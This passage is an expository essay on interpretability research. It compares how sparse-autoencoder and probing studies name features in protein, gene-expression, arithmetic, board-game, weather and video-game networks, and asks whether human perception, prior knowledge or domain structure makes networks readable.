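A protein language model takes in a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. During training, a program hides some of the letters, about 15 percent for the widely used model ESM-2, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. The research institute Biohub offers a newer model, ESMC. The example input in Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* is the human enzyme Src, written as a string of more than 500 letters that begins MGSNKSKPKDASQ. A specialist might notice the letters DFG in the second half, which most enzymes of this type share, but other biologists would have to look the sequence up.

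A person can't tell what a protein does by reading its string of letters, because its function depends on its shape. The chain folds up, and amino acids far apart in the string can end up side by side. In the enzyme subtilisin, for example, the three amino acids that carry out the reaction are at positions 137, 168 and 325.

DNA models such as Evo 2 take in the four bases as the letters A, C, G and T. A person can read every letter without seeing where a gene begins or whether changing one letter would cause a disease.

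Other networks take in the activity of genes in a single cell. Geneformer receives a ranked list of the names of the cell's active genes, without their levels of activity. A similar network, scGPT, receives those levels as well. Biologists know many of the names, but a cell's list can contain about 2,000 of them, and a reader can learn very little from their order.

Small molecules usually enter a network as SMILES strings or as graphs, which list the atoms and the bonds between them. A chemist can recognise an acid or a ring in a drawing of a molecule, but generally can't tell from the drawing whether the molecule will bind to a particular protein.

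Like the atom types in the protein-ligand network, these symbols can anchor a first layer but are much less help with deeper units.

### How a feature gets a name

Researchers usually name a feature by matching the residues or proteins that activate it to labels in a database. Besides Swiss-Prot, they can use InterPro, which combines several databases of protein families and domains (parts of a protein that fold as units). In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) searched more than 20 sources, checked whether the regions that activate a feature have similar shapes, and had a language model write descriptions.

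Researchers can also see where a feature is active on the protein's three-dimensional structure. A figure in *ProtSAE* colours a protein red where a feature is active and marks the known manganese binding site in green. Even someone who knows no biochemistry can see whether the colours overlap. However, this comparison works only because somebody had already found the binding site. Without the green marks, the viewer would see only a red patch on a folded chain.

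ProtSAE uses concept labels during training rather than afterwards. It reserves some features for chosen concepts and trains each one to be active only on proteins with its concept. The remaining features are free to represent anything else. Training also takes account of logical relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another. The reserved features are easier to name, but they work partly like probes, so their names are weaker evidence of how the original network organises its information.

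Language models can do some of the searching. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* reports that one team gave Claude information from a protein network, and Claude added annotations such as protein names, families and related pathways. The features in this study mostly represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes, according to MIT News. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found some features specific to one protein family and others that were more general.

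Features that detect protein families can make a network look as if it represents function when it may not. Related proteins have similar sequences and often the same function, so a feature that identifies a family by a few amino acids will match the label for that function, even if those amino acids don't contribute to it.

This may apply to many of the labelled features in *RumiFold*, a study of a language model that learned to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins in English. Most of them detect a protein family or domain and are active on only a few residues of each member. About one feature in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue. The best example responds to histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96), and another responds to cysteines that bond with each other (F1 of 0.75).

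### Why the label counts differ

The share of named features ranges across studies from about an eighth to all. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted and how strict they were.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* found that 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts had at least one matching feature in the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 (ESM2-3B). A match required an F1 above 0.5, with recall counted by domain. In the eight-million-parameter version, 72 or 95 concepts had a match, depending on the type of autoencoder. The larger network matched about 76 percent of domains but only about 16 percent of motifs, which are short patterns of amino acids.

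The ESM2-3B dictionary covered about half of these concepts, but its 20,480 features formed at most 2,677 matches with them. Even if every match involved a different feature, about 87 percent of the features would have no match.

*RumiFold* counted features and found a similar result. Of these features, 13.7 percent had labels under its rule, which compares each feature with an untrained dictionary. Only 1.1 percent of the untrained dictionary's own features had labels, so chance explains little of the result.

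Two networks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether we count labelled features or concepts that have a dedicated feature. RumiFold receives its proteins from ESMC, and 21.3 percent of the features in an autoencoder trained on that input had labels. The autoencoder had more labelled features than RumiFold, but most of them detected families. Only 7 of 69 concepts for active sites had a dedicated feature in it, compared with 19 in RumiFold.

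The figure of 52.4 percent for Geneformer comes from an easier test. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on all 18 layers and obtained 82,525 features that were active at least occasionally. A program labeled a feature if the 20 genes that activated it most overlapped significantly more than expected by chance with at least one known gene set from five databases.

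Suppose that 5 of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a pathway that contains 100 of the 20,000 human genes. A random set of 20 genes would include an average of 0.1 genes from the pathway, and the probability of it including five or more is less than one in ten million. The overlap is clearly not due to chance, but 15 of the feature's top 20 genes are outside the pathway, and the other 95 genes in the pathway are not among the top 20.

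The share of features with labels also depends on the layer and the network. In Geneformer, it fell from 58.6 percent at the first layer to 45.4 percent at the ninth, then rose above 55 percent before falling again. The same method labeled only 31.0 percent of scGPT's features. Kendiukhov doesn't report the share for an untrained dictionary, so it is hard to tell how much of either network's share comes from training.

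In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features of one ESMC autoencoder. The agents assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to binding sites, 1,189 to catalysis and the rest to other categories. This complete coverage does not show that the descriptions are correct.

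| Network | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2-3B | 233 of 476 concepts | A feature with an F1 above 0.5 |
| RumiFold | 13.7% of features | Better prediction of a concept than an untrained dictionary gives |
| ESMC, as RumiFold's input | 21.3% of features | The same |
| Geneformer | 52.4% of features | Significant overlap between 20 genes and a known set |
| ESMC, Biohub's autoencoder | 100% of features | A description by GPT-5 agents |

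The two ESMC results make the clearest comparison. Both autoencoders have 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, though they were trained on different layers. The gap between 21.3 and 100 percent probably comes much more from the different rules than from the different layers.

Researchers also choose how many features a dictionary has. Biohub offers dictionaries with 8,192 to 131,072 features for the same layer of ESMC. A small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers and calcium-binding loops. The same biology could therefore appear as one labelled feature or several.

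Hu and colleagues show that ESMC's features are useful. They trained a simple classifier to assign microbial enzymes to 161 classes. Given only a list of the 64 most active features in each protein, it was right 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent when given three-letter fragments of the sequence. BLASTp, a standard search for similar proteins, reached 80.5 percent. The classifier never used the features' descriptions, so these results don't test whether the descriptions are accurate.

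The descriptions of the most informative features made biochemical sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break bonds, the top feature's description was about the arrangement of the amino acids that carry out this reaction in many hydrolases. This is encouraging but covers only a few features. A better test would have a judge use each description to predict the feature's activity on new proteins, as Simon and Zou did with Claude.

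### Naming features by the shape of the chain

Database labels often cover a whole domain, while a feature may be active on only a few residues within it. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, therefore tried to use the protein's local shape to predict where a feature is active. They studied three of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, with 10,240 features per layer.

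For each feature, they took up to 500 proteins that activated it strongly, and counted a residue as active if its activation was in the top fifth of the feature's nonzero activations. They got the proteins' shapes from AlphaFold, a network that predicts them, and reduced each residue to one point on the chain. They described the chain's shape around each residue with 44 numbers, most of them calculated from a stretch of 21 residues.

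One of these numbers is based on curvature. If c_i is the position of residue i, then the direction of the chain there is

$$T_i = \frac{c_{i+1}-c_{i-1}}{\lVert c_{i+1}-c_{i-1}\rVert}$$

and its curvature is

$$\kappa_i = \lVert T_{i-1}\times T_i\rVert$$

This is the sine of the angle between two successive directions. It is 0 where the chain runs straight and 1 where it turns by 90 degrees. Other numbers measure how the chain twists, how flat it is, and how many residues from distant parts of the chain lie nearby. Five numbers give the proportions of broad types of amino acid, such as charged ones, but the geometric numbers mattered far more in the features that the method predicted best.

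A classifier learned to predict from the 44 numbers whether each residue activated the feature. Setlur and colleagues scored it by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. One common way to calculate this is to rank the residues by the classifier's score and average the precision at each active residue. For example, if three residues are active and the classifier ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which average 0.6. A typical feature is active on about 1 percent of residues, so random guessing would score about 0.01.

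To test for significance, they shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times and compared the scores. The results in the table are corrected for the number of features tested. The last three columns are percentages of the significant features.

| Layer | Significant (% of features) | PR-AUC below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4 | 95.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 81.7 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
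| 6 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

At layer 4, shape was significantly related to 92.8 percent of features, but only 17 percent of all features had a PR-AUC of at least 0.3. A score of 0.2 is twenty times what guessing would give, but most of the residues the classifier picked would still be wrong.

The shuffling also makes the test easier to pass. Active residues are often neighbours, and neighbouring residues have similar surroundings, but the shuffle scatters them along the chain. A stricter test would move each block of active residues intact to a new place. At layer 4, Setlur and colleagues made the test stricter in another way, by retraining the classifier after each shuffle, and the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3 percent.

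Shape was more useful for telling apart features that share a database label. At layer 4, four features correctly had the same InterPro label, for a domain found in certain enzymes that use ATP, the cell's fuel. But in one protein they were active in different places: two on different parts of a region rich in helices, another on the links between two such regions, and the last on a region further along. Classifiers predicted all four well, with PR-AUCs above 0.65.

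To test this beyond the example, Setlur and colleagues compared how much each feature's classifier relied on each of the 44 numbers. They counted two features as distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their classifiers' patterns of reliance was below 0.5. By this rule, shape could distinguish features in 77.5 percent of the layer 4 cases where they shared a label. The rule might overstate the differences, since many of the 44 numbers overlap and two classifiers could use different ones to detect the same shape. The four features in the example are more convincing evidence because they were usually active on entirely different residues.

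The smallest ESM-2 can't predict a full protein structure, but researchers can extract a contact map from it, which gives the probability that each pair of residues lies close together in space. The activity of one feature, number 373, was related to how far apart these close residues are in the sequence. Setlur and colleagues gradually switched the feature off in the 20 proteins that activated it most, and this sequence distance, calculated from the contact map, changed steadily as the feature got weaker.

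It is unclear whether switching off feature 373 reduces or increases the predicted contacts. According to the study's text, it reduced them for residues 13 to 48 places apart, but according to the plot's caption, it increased them for residues 25 to 48 places apart. In a larger test with 200 features and 947 proteins, removing a feature often changed the related property more than removing a control feature did. The larger test is evidence that the network uses some of these features to represent shape, though the test on feature 373 can't confirm exactly what that feature does.

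Comparing ESM-2's features with AlphaFold's structures could be circular, because those structures are predictions and both models learned from protein sequences. A feature might match a pattern in AlphaFold's predictions rather than in real proteins. Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven proteins with experimentally determined structures, and no PR-AUC changed by more than about 0.03.

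This is reassuring but limited. For five of the seven proteins, the predicted and real structures differed by less than half an ångström (an ångström is about the size of an atom), so the scores could hardly have changed. The other two are more informative because their structures differed by 1.5 and 5.0 ångströms. Their scores still changed little, from 0.488 to 0.516 and from 0.302 to 0.283. A stronger check would use many proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts wrongly.

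### Interventions in protein networks

ESM2-3B supplies the input to ESMFold, a network that predicts full protein structures, so researchers can see how steering changes a protein's predicted shape. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature related to how strongly amino acids avoid water. The researchers steered this feature toward water-loving amino acids while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The predicted surface area that water can reach grew by 31.5 percent, and the overall fold stayed roughly the same.

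Steering had this kind of effect even when ESMFold also received the correct amino-acid sequence, so the effect did not depend on changing the sequence. A simple probe might have worked as well, according to the study. Still, researchers can both see the effect in a picture and measure it.

RumiFold has a more convenient output, because it answers in English. *RumiFold* reports a test on 1,448 enzymes that the model had correctly identified as catalytic. The researchers replaced the residues that carry out the reaction, and two neighbours on each side, with the simple amino acid alanine. The model then no longer identified 32 percent of the enzymes as catalytic, compared with 3 percent when the same number of random residues changed. The researchers then kept the altered sequence but restored the original activations at the catalytic residues, which brought back 90 percent of the lost answers,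 compared with 3 percent when they restored activations elsewhere.

The model's answer therefore depended on what it had stored at those residues. But the researchers did not switch off or steer their autoencoder's features, so the experiment doesn't test whether the names given to those features are accurate. They also added a direction for a chosen function to the activations. Adding the direction for RNA binding made the model attribute RNA binding to 76 percent of proteins that lacked it, but the edits also removed many of the model's other answers.

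Laboratory measurements can be used to check features without relying on a network's output. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2025) compared features with the measured effects of mutations. Proteins lost more function when a mutation pushed a named feature below its normal activation at more positions. The autoencoders had not been trained on these measurements. The result is still a correlation, but it links the features to what real proteins do.

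### Genes that are active together

A cell controls its genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that increase or decrease the activity of genes. Kendiukhov wanted to know whether Geneformer represents which factor controls which genes, or only which genes tend to be active together.

The features seem to represent groups of related genes. At layer 12, Kendiukhov removed 50 labelled features one at a time and compared the effect on genes that matched the feature's label with the effect on other genes. The median ratio of the first effect to the second was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. For scGPT, the median was 0.98, so the effect was about the same for both groups, but that test is hard to interpret because it gave every gene the same activity level.

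Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer represents which genes control which others, using cells in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. For 92 of the 100 genes tested, this changed the activity of at least one feature. Among them were 48 transcription factors with known targets. If Geneformer represented what these factors control, turning one down should have affected features for its targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48, or 6 percent, far below the 30 percent that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

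A plausible reason is that Geneformer learned from cells as they were, not from experiments that changed a gene. If gene A controls both B and C, B and C will often be active together, even though neither controls the other. A network can then predict C from B without representing A's role. Kendiukhov suggests also training networks like Geneformer to predict the effects of such experiments.

The autoencoder might also have missed the relevant features because its training data came from a single type of cell. Kendiukhov therefore trained new ones on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time five factors succeeded instead of three, but none of the original three was among them, so some or all of the successes could be due to chance.

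Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the autoencoder. This may well be right, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The database of known targets is incomplete, and some targets may not respond in the cell type tested. Turning down a gene also changed only about 2.5 features on average, so there were few chances for a match. The experiment does show that a label such as "cell cycle" can be accurate without the network representing how the cell cycle works.

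### Features that match nothing known

A feature without a label could represent biology that nobody has discovered, something known but missing from the database, or a quirk of the autoencoder. In a layer of Geneformer, 95 percent or more of unlabelled features tended to be active alongside labelled ones. But the features of each layer fell into only 6 to 12 large groups, so almost any feature would have shared a group with labelled ones.

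Protein shape can help where databases have no entries. Setlur and colleagues applied their classifiers to 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. At layer 4, the classifiers used shape to predict 376 features with a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on the families that activated them, and 3,875 families had at least one feature predicted this well. Researchers can therefore tell which kinds of shape some unknown proteins probably contain, but not what the proteins do.

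Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but they found these groups by searching domain labels for keywords, not by using ESMC's features. Biohub describes much of the biology in its atlas of 6.8 billion proteins as never annotated, so the atlas is a place to search for discoveries.

In one case from *RumiFold*, the model's answer about the function of the human protein TMEM68 drew more on one histidine than on any other residue. Erasing what the model had stored at that residue lowered the probability it gave to catalytic activity from 0.85 to 0.65. Laboratory experiments had identified this histidine as essential in 2023, but the model had no site labels for the protein. The result confirmed a known finding, which biologists could also have guessed by comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes.

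Nobody knows yet whether the mouse protein DORIP1 cuts other proteins. The model predicted that it does and relied most on a cysteine at position 57, but a separate classifier built on the model gave this function a low score. A laboratory could test whether DORIP1 cuts proteins, and whether it stops when that cysteine is replaced.

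## Whether perception, prior knowledge or simple structure explains the differences

In biology, databases do some of the work that eyesight does for pictures, which raises the question of how much perception matters at all. The case for perception rests on four premises:

1. To read a variable inside a network, a person has to connect it to something that person already understands.
2. Inputs that people can perceive supply this connection at no cost.
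3. Layers far from an anchor lose the connection.
4. For other inputs, researchers have to supply it with a rendering, labels or a theory.

Two explanations other than perception fit much of the same evidence. People may have more knowledge and more labels for pictures and text than for joint angles. Alternatively, some domains may have simple, local structure, such as edges that form curves and curves that form wheels, which networks copy and researchers then find. Photographs and English text are perceivable, well labelled and highly structured, so studying them can't separate the three explanations. Networks for arithmetic, board games, weather and video games are more useful because in each at least one of these advantages is missing or varies.

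### Bare numbers and the right theory

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. The network receives each number as a list of 113 digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0. These lists don't look like anything to a person, and the list for 5 is no more like the list for 6 than like the list for 80, but the researchers still worked out the network's algorithm.

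The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by rotating. On the 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

$$s(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here a and b are the numbers to add, P is the modulus, α_k is a weight, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to P go around the circle. If the clock used only k = 1 with a weight of 1, the right answer, 2, would score 1 and its neighbour, 3, would score only slightly less, 0.87. At k = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, so adding this frequency with the same weight raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbour's to 0.

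Nanda and colleagues discovered this with Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network relied on five frequencies. When they replaced its output scores with the formula for those five, its loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

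Perception is therefore not necessary for reading a network. But we can't tell from this result whether prior knowledge or simple structure made the network readable, because the researchers knew the mathematics of circles and the task is extremely simple.

Modular multiplication helps to separate the two. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network of the same design as the one for addition and analysed it with the numbers in a different order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 17 modulo 113. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, 496 of the 512 hidden units followed a single frequency almost entirely, compared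 with none when the numbers were in their usual order.

Both analyses were of the same trained network, so simple structure alone does not make a network readable, and someone also has to know where to look. This resembles the shuffled photographs, except that restoring the order took algebra instead of eyesight. Nguyen's analyses only describe the network and don't include removing the key frequencies to check that the network needs them.

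Researchers can have the right theory and still disagree about which algorithm a network uses. After the 2023 result, other researchers reported that some networks average the two positions on the circle instead of rotating, and treated this as a different algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both kinds of network follow one general method. In this method, each unit narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the output is the number that all the groups share. For instance, if an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In trained networks the groups are only approximate.

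Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, made the inputs perceivable. They used pictures of letters for the numbers, from A for 0 to W for 22, and trained a network to draw the letter for the sum. When each letter always had the same picture, the network again used a few frequencies and the same rules of trigonometry. Being able to recognise the letters didn't help in finding the algorithm, because the shape of a C has nothing to do with the number 2, so Kim and colleagues needed Fourier analysis too. Looking at the inputs helps to identify a network's variables only when those variables concern what people perceive.

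### Board games

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *OthelloGPT*, the network studied in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), receives a list of moves such as "D3", never the board itself, and predicts which moves are legal next. People can read the moves but would have to replay the game to know the position. A short program can replay it for them, so researchers have a correct label for every square.

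At first the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations for each label, got about 75 percent of squares right, while more complex probes did much better. This suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes reached 99.6 percent. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed direction could have matched "black".

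Interventions confirmed the new labels. Pushing a square's activations from "yours" to "mine" made the network predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, its predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position with the push and 2.72 without it.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of this a probe could achieve without the network. Its comparison probes received only a record of where discs had been placed, which left out all flips.

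| Labels | Accuracy from placements alone (%) | Accuracy from the network's activations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 80.8 | 98.6 |

With the original labels, the activations revealed no more than the placements did. Only probes trained on labels based on whose turn it was could show that the network tracks flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that after the directions for these labels were erased, a newly trained probe's accuracy was 33 percent, down from 99.4 percent and no better than guessing among three labels. The network therefore seems to have no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

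The Othello results are strong evidence that prior knowledge matters, and they show that having the right labels matters more than having many. The board looked poorly represented under one set of labels and was almost perfectly readable under the other, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes the same pattern in language models trained on chess games.

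**AlphaZero.** Chess has many more human concepts to look for. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose scoring rules cover ideas such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 more, including forks and pins. Probes predicted many of these concepts better from the network's hidden layers than from its input.

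AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have learned these concepts by imitating people. It probably learned them because they are useful to any chess player, human or machine. This supports the idea that networks copy the structure of their domain. But McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes don't show whether AlphaZero uses the concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. They searched for directions related to its plans over several moves, and kept those that added something absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They tested whether four grandmasters could also learn these concepts from examples. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on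 the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 12 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 | 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 | 12 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, and the new puzzles may have been easier. In at least one case, a grandmaster seems not to have learned the concept. The experiment is still a reason to weaken the first premise, because people may not need to understand a concept beforehand if they understand the examples well enough to learn it from them. A grandmaster can learn a good deal from four chess positions, but an engineer probably could not learn as much from four lists of joint angles.

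Recent work has moved to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the engine's computations into sparse features and tested the names given to those features against the rules of chess. An early feature for the opponent's knights had perfect precision and recall. One for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen had a precision of 67 percent but a recall of only 10 percent, perhaps because several narrower features each cover part of the concept. Three chess players, who did not see the names, rated how consistently features responded to one thing. One type of sparse feature averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units.

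Leela also contradicts the premise that layers far from an anchor lose their meaning. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to show which move each layer would choose. Every layer had recognisable preferences. In one puzzle, early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and the last selected the winning knight sacrifice. In a tournament between layers, the first had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 609 and the full network 2,268.

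A researcher can correctly read a move from one of Leela's middle layers and still mispredict the move it plays. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solved but the full network got wrong. Steering the network away from its bias toward safe play recovered the correct solution in 71.7 percent of such puzzles.

### Weather that can be mapped

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. People can't see air pressure, but they can view it as a map. A single map is easy to take in, but GraphCast's full input combines several quantities at up to 37 levels of the atmosphere. Each list of activations in its hidden layers belongs to one of 40,962 points on the globe, so the activations can be mapped too.

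In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on these activations and mapped where each feature was active. Using existing labels for tropical cyclones, they found a feature that matched the storms with an F1 of 0.48, while the best single unit reached 0.01. Strengthening the feature made the hurricane in a forecast stronger.

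Two other features tracked the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, even though GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette recognised them by comparing the maps with published records of the ice. Drawing a hidden layer as a map can therefore reveal a quantity missing from the input, if someone has measured that quantity elsewhere. The evidence is only a correlation, and the features might instead respond to cold air that comes and goes with the ice.

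Some of the structure comes directly from the weather, since even features from a GraphCast with random weights had daily and yearly cycles. Those features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features matched weather patterns more closely. Other features in the trained network followed the grid on which GraphCast does its calculations. Weather labels and atmospheric theory would not explain these, but the researchers could identify them because they knew how the network was built. The fourth premise should therefore include knowledge of the network's design among the possible sources of meaning.

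Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested whether the cyclone result depends on one autoencoder. They trained five on the same layer from different random starts and compared them with records of 205 cyclones. Every autoencoder contained features related to cyclones, but the best feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and each property of a storm was related to several features. Referring to "the cyclone feature" is therefore a simplification.

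They also compared the best feature in each layer with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later. Features from early layers matched the present position better, and those from deeper layers matched the future position better. Someone who checked deep layers only against the present position would wrongly conclude that those layers held less information about the storm.

*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes a way to read a weather model's middle layers without an autoencoder, by applying the model's own output stage to them, much as the logit lens does in a language model. The resulting maps show features such as fronts taking shape from layer to layer. The method works only if directions keep the same meaning throughout the network, and the representation changed abruptly where a model switched to a coarser or finer grid.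 Together with the results from Leela, this suggests that a layer's connection to an anchor depends more on whether the representation changes between them than on how many layers separate them.

Weather data can be rendered as images and is also well labelled, so we can't use it to work out which of the two matters more. It may also suit present tools less well than text does. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions whether features that add together suit the atmosphere, and proposes features with thresholds and other non-linear responses. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that autoencoders designed to account for rotation found more useful features in a network for synthetic images. Part of the difference between modalities may come from using tools built for language models.

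### The same pixels with more varied training

*Understanding RL Vision* compared networks while perception and human knowledge stayed the same. The networks played CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. Every network received pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, but the number of training levels ranged from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network on whether the features focused on consistent objects and affected the network's predictions in a sensible way. The table averages their ratings over two networks for each number of levels.

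| Training levels | Features judged readable (%) | New levels completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 74 |
| 3,000 | 35 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 97 |
| 100,000 | 84 | 99 |

The article explains the result with a diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. A network trained on 100 game levels can memorise them, and its features often focus on irrelevant background objects. With 100,000 game levels, memorising no longer works, so the network has to detect saws and coins wherever they appear.

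Readability also varied between layers of the CoinRun network. Features were much easier to read in the third of its five convolutional layers, which detects objects, than in the others. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, but its visual patterns are few and its rules are simple, so the layers before and after the third had less variety to learn from. Feature visualization produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, although the inputs were ordinary pictures.

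The ratings were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of features readable and the other 8.75 percent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The article calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". But the trend is large, and neither the pixels nor the researchers' knowledge of the game can explain it, since both were the same for every network.

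The second premise is therefore too strong. People can easily inspect examples of inputs they can perceive, but a unit may respond to a pattern that has no name. The hypothesis might also explain why late layers of the robot policy π0.5 stored coordinates rather than objects, since objects in its training data were usually in the same places. Retraining the policy with objects in varied places would be a good test of this.

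### A decisive experiment

The evidence best fits a combination of the three explanations. Training and the structure of the domain determine whether a network contains an orderly variable, and whether anyone can recognise that variable depends on what they already know. When the variable concerns something people can see or hear, perception gives them that knowledge quickly. However, the networks above differ in size, task, labels and how much work people put into them, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

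A clean experiment would hold the architecture, the amount of training data, the labels and the effort fixed, and change one factor at a time. Kim and colleagues come close by changing numbers into pictures while keeping the task, but they also used a different kind of network. It would be better to change only what the human analysts see. CoinRun would suit this well:

- **Structure.** Train two networks of the same design on the same number of frames, one with 100 levels and the other with 100,000.
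- **Perception.** Show half of the analysts ordinary frames and the other half frames whose pixels have all been shuffled in the same way. The networks still receive the ordinary frames, so their activations stay the same.
- **Knowledge.** Give half of each group a list of the objects in every frame and their positions.

The experimenters would randomly assign analysts to the eight resulting combinations, give everyone the same tools and number of hours, and not reveal how each network was trained. Each analyst would describe a set of features, then predict how active they are on new frames and what happens when the experimenters switch them off. Scoring these predictions against the network's actual results would make the groups comparable.

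If structure matters most, analysts in all groups should do better on the network with varied training. If perception matters most, ordinary frames should help even when everyone has the list. Suppose the average correlation between predicted and real activity were 0.6 with ordinary frames and no list, 0.1 with shuffled frames and no list, and 0.55 with shuffled frames and the list. The labels in the list would then have restored nine tenths of the correlation lost when analysts couldn't see the game.

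A complete list of objects would make labels seem more useful than they are in practice, since real databases have gaps. The experimenters should repeat the test with a list that leaves out, say, all the saws. Analysts who see ordinary frames could still notice that a feature responds to saws, while those with shuffled frames would probably miss it. Perception is likely to matter most in this case, because people can notice things in a picture that nobody labeled.

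The same design would work for a simulated walking robot, with an animation replacing the ordinary frames and plots of the joint angles replacing the shuffled frames. The list could give the slope of the ground and when each foot lands. The animation would also have to show inputs that aren't visible in the robot's movement, such as the policy's previous command.

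## Whether interpretability research favours what humans can perceive

Comparisons between networks can mislead if researchers have treated the networks differently. Researchers may study pictures and text more than other data, count a method as successful only when its features make sense to people, or publish only the features they can name. Any of these habits would make networks for perceivable inputs look more readable than other networks, even if they weren't.

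### What researchers study

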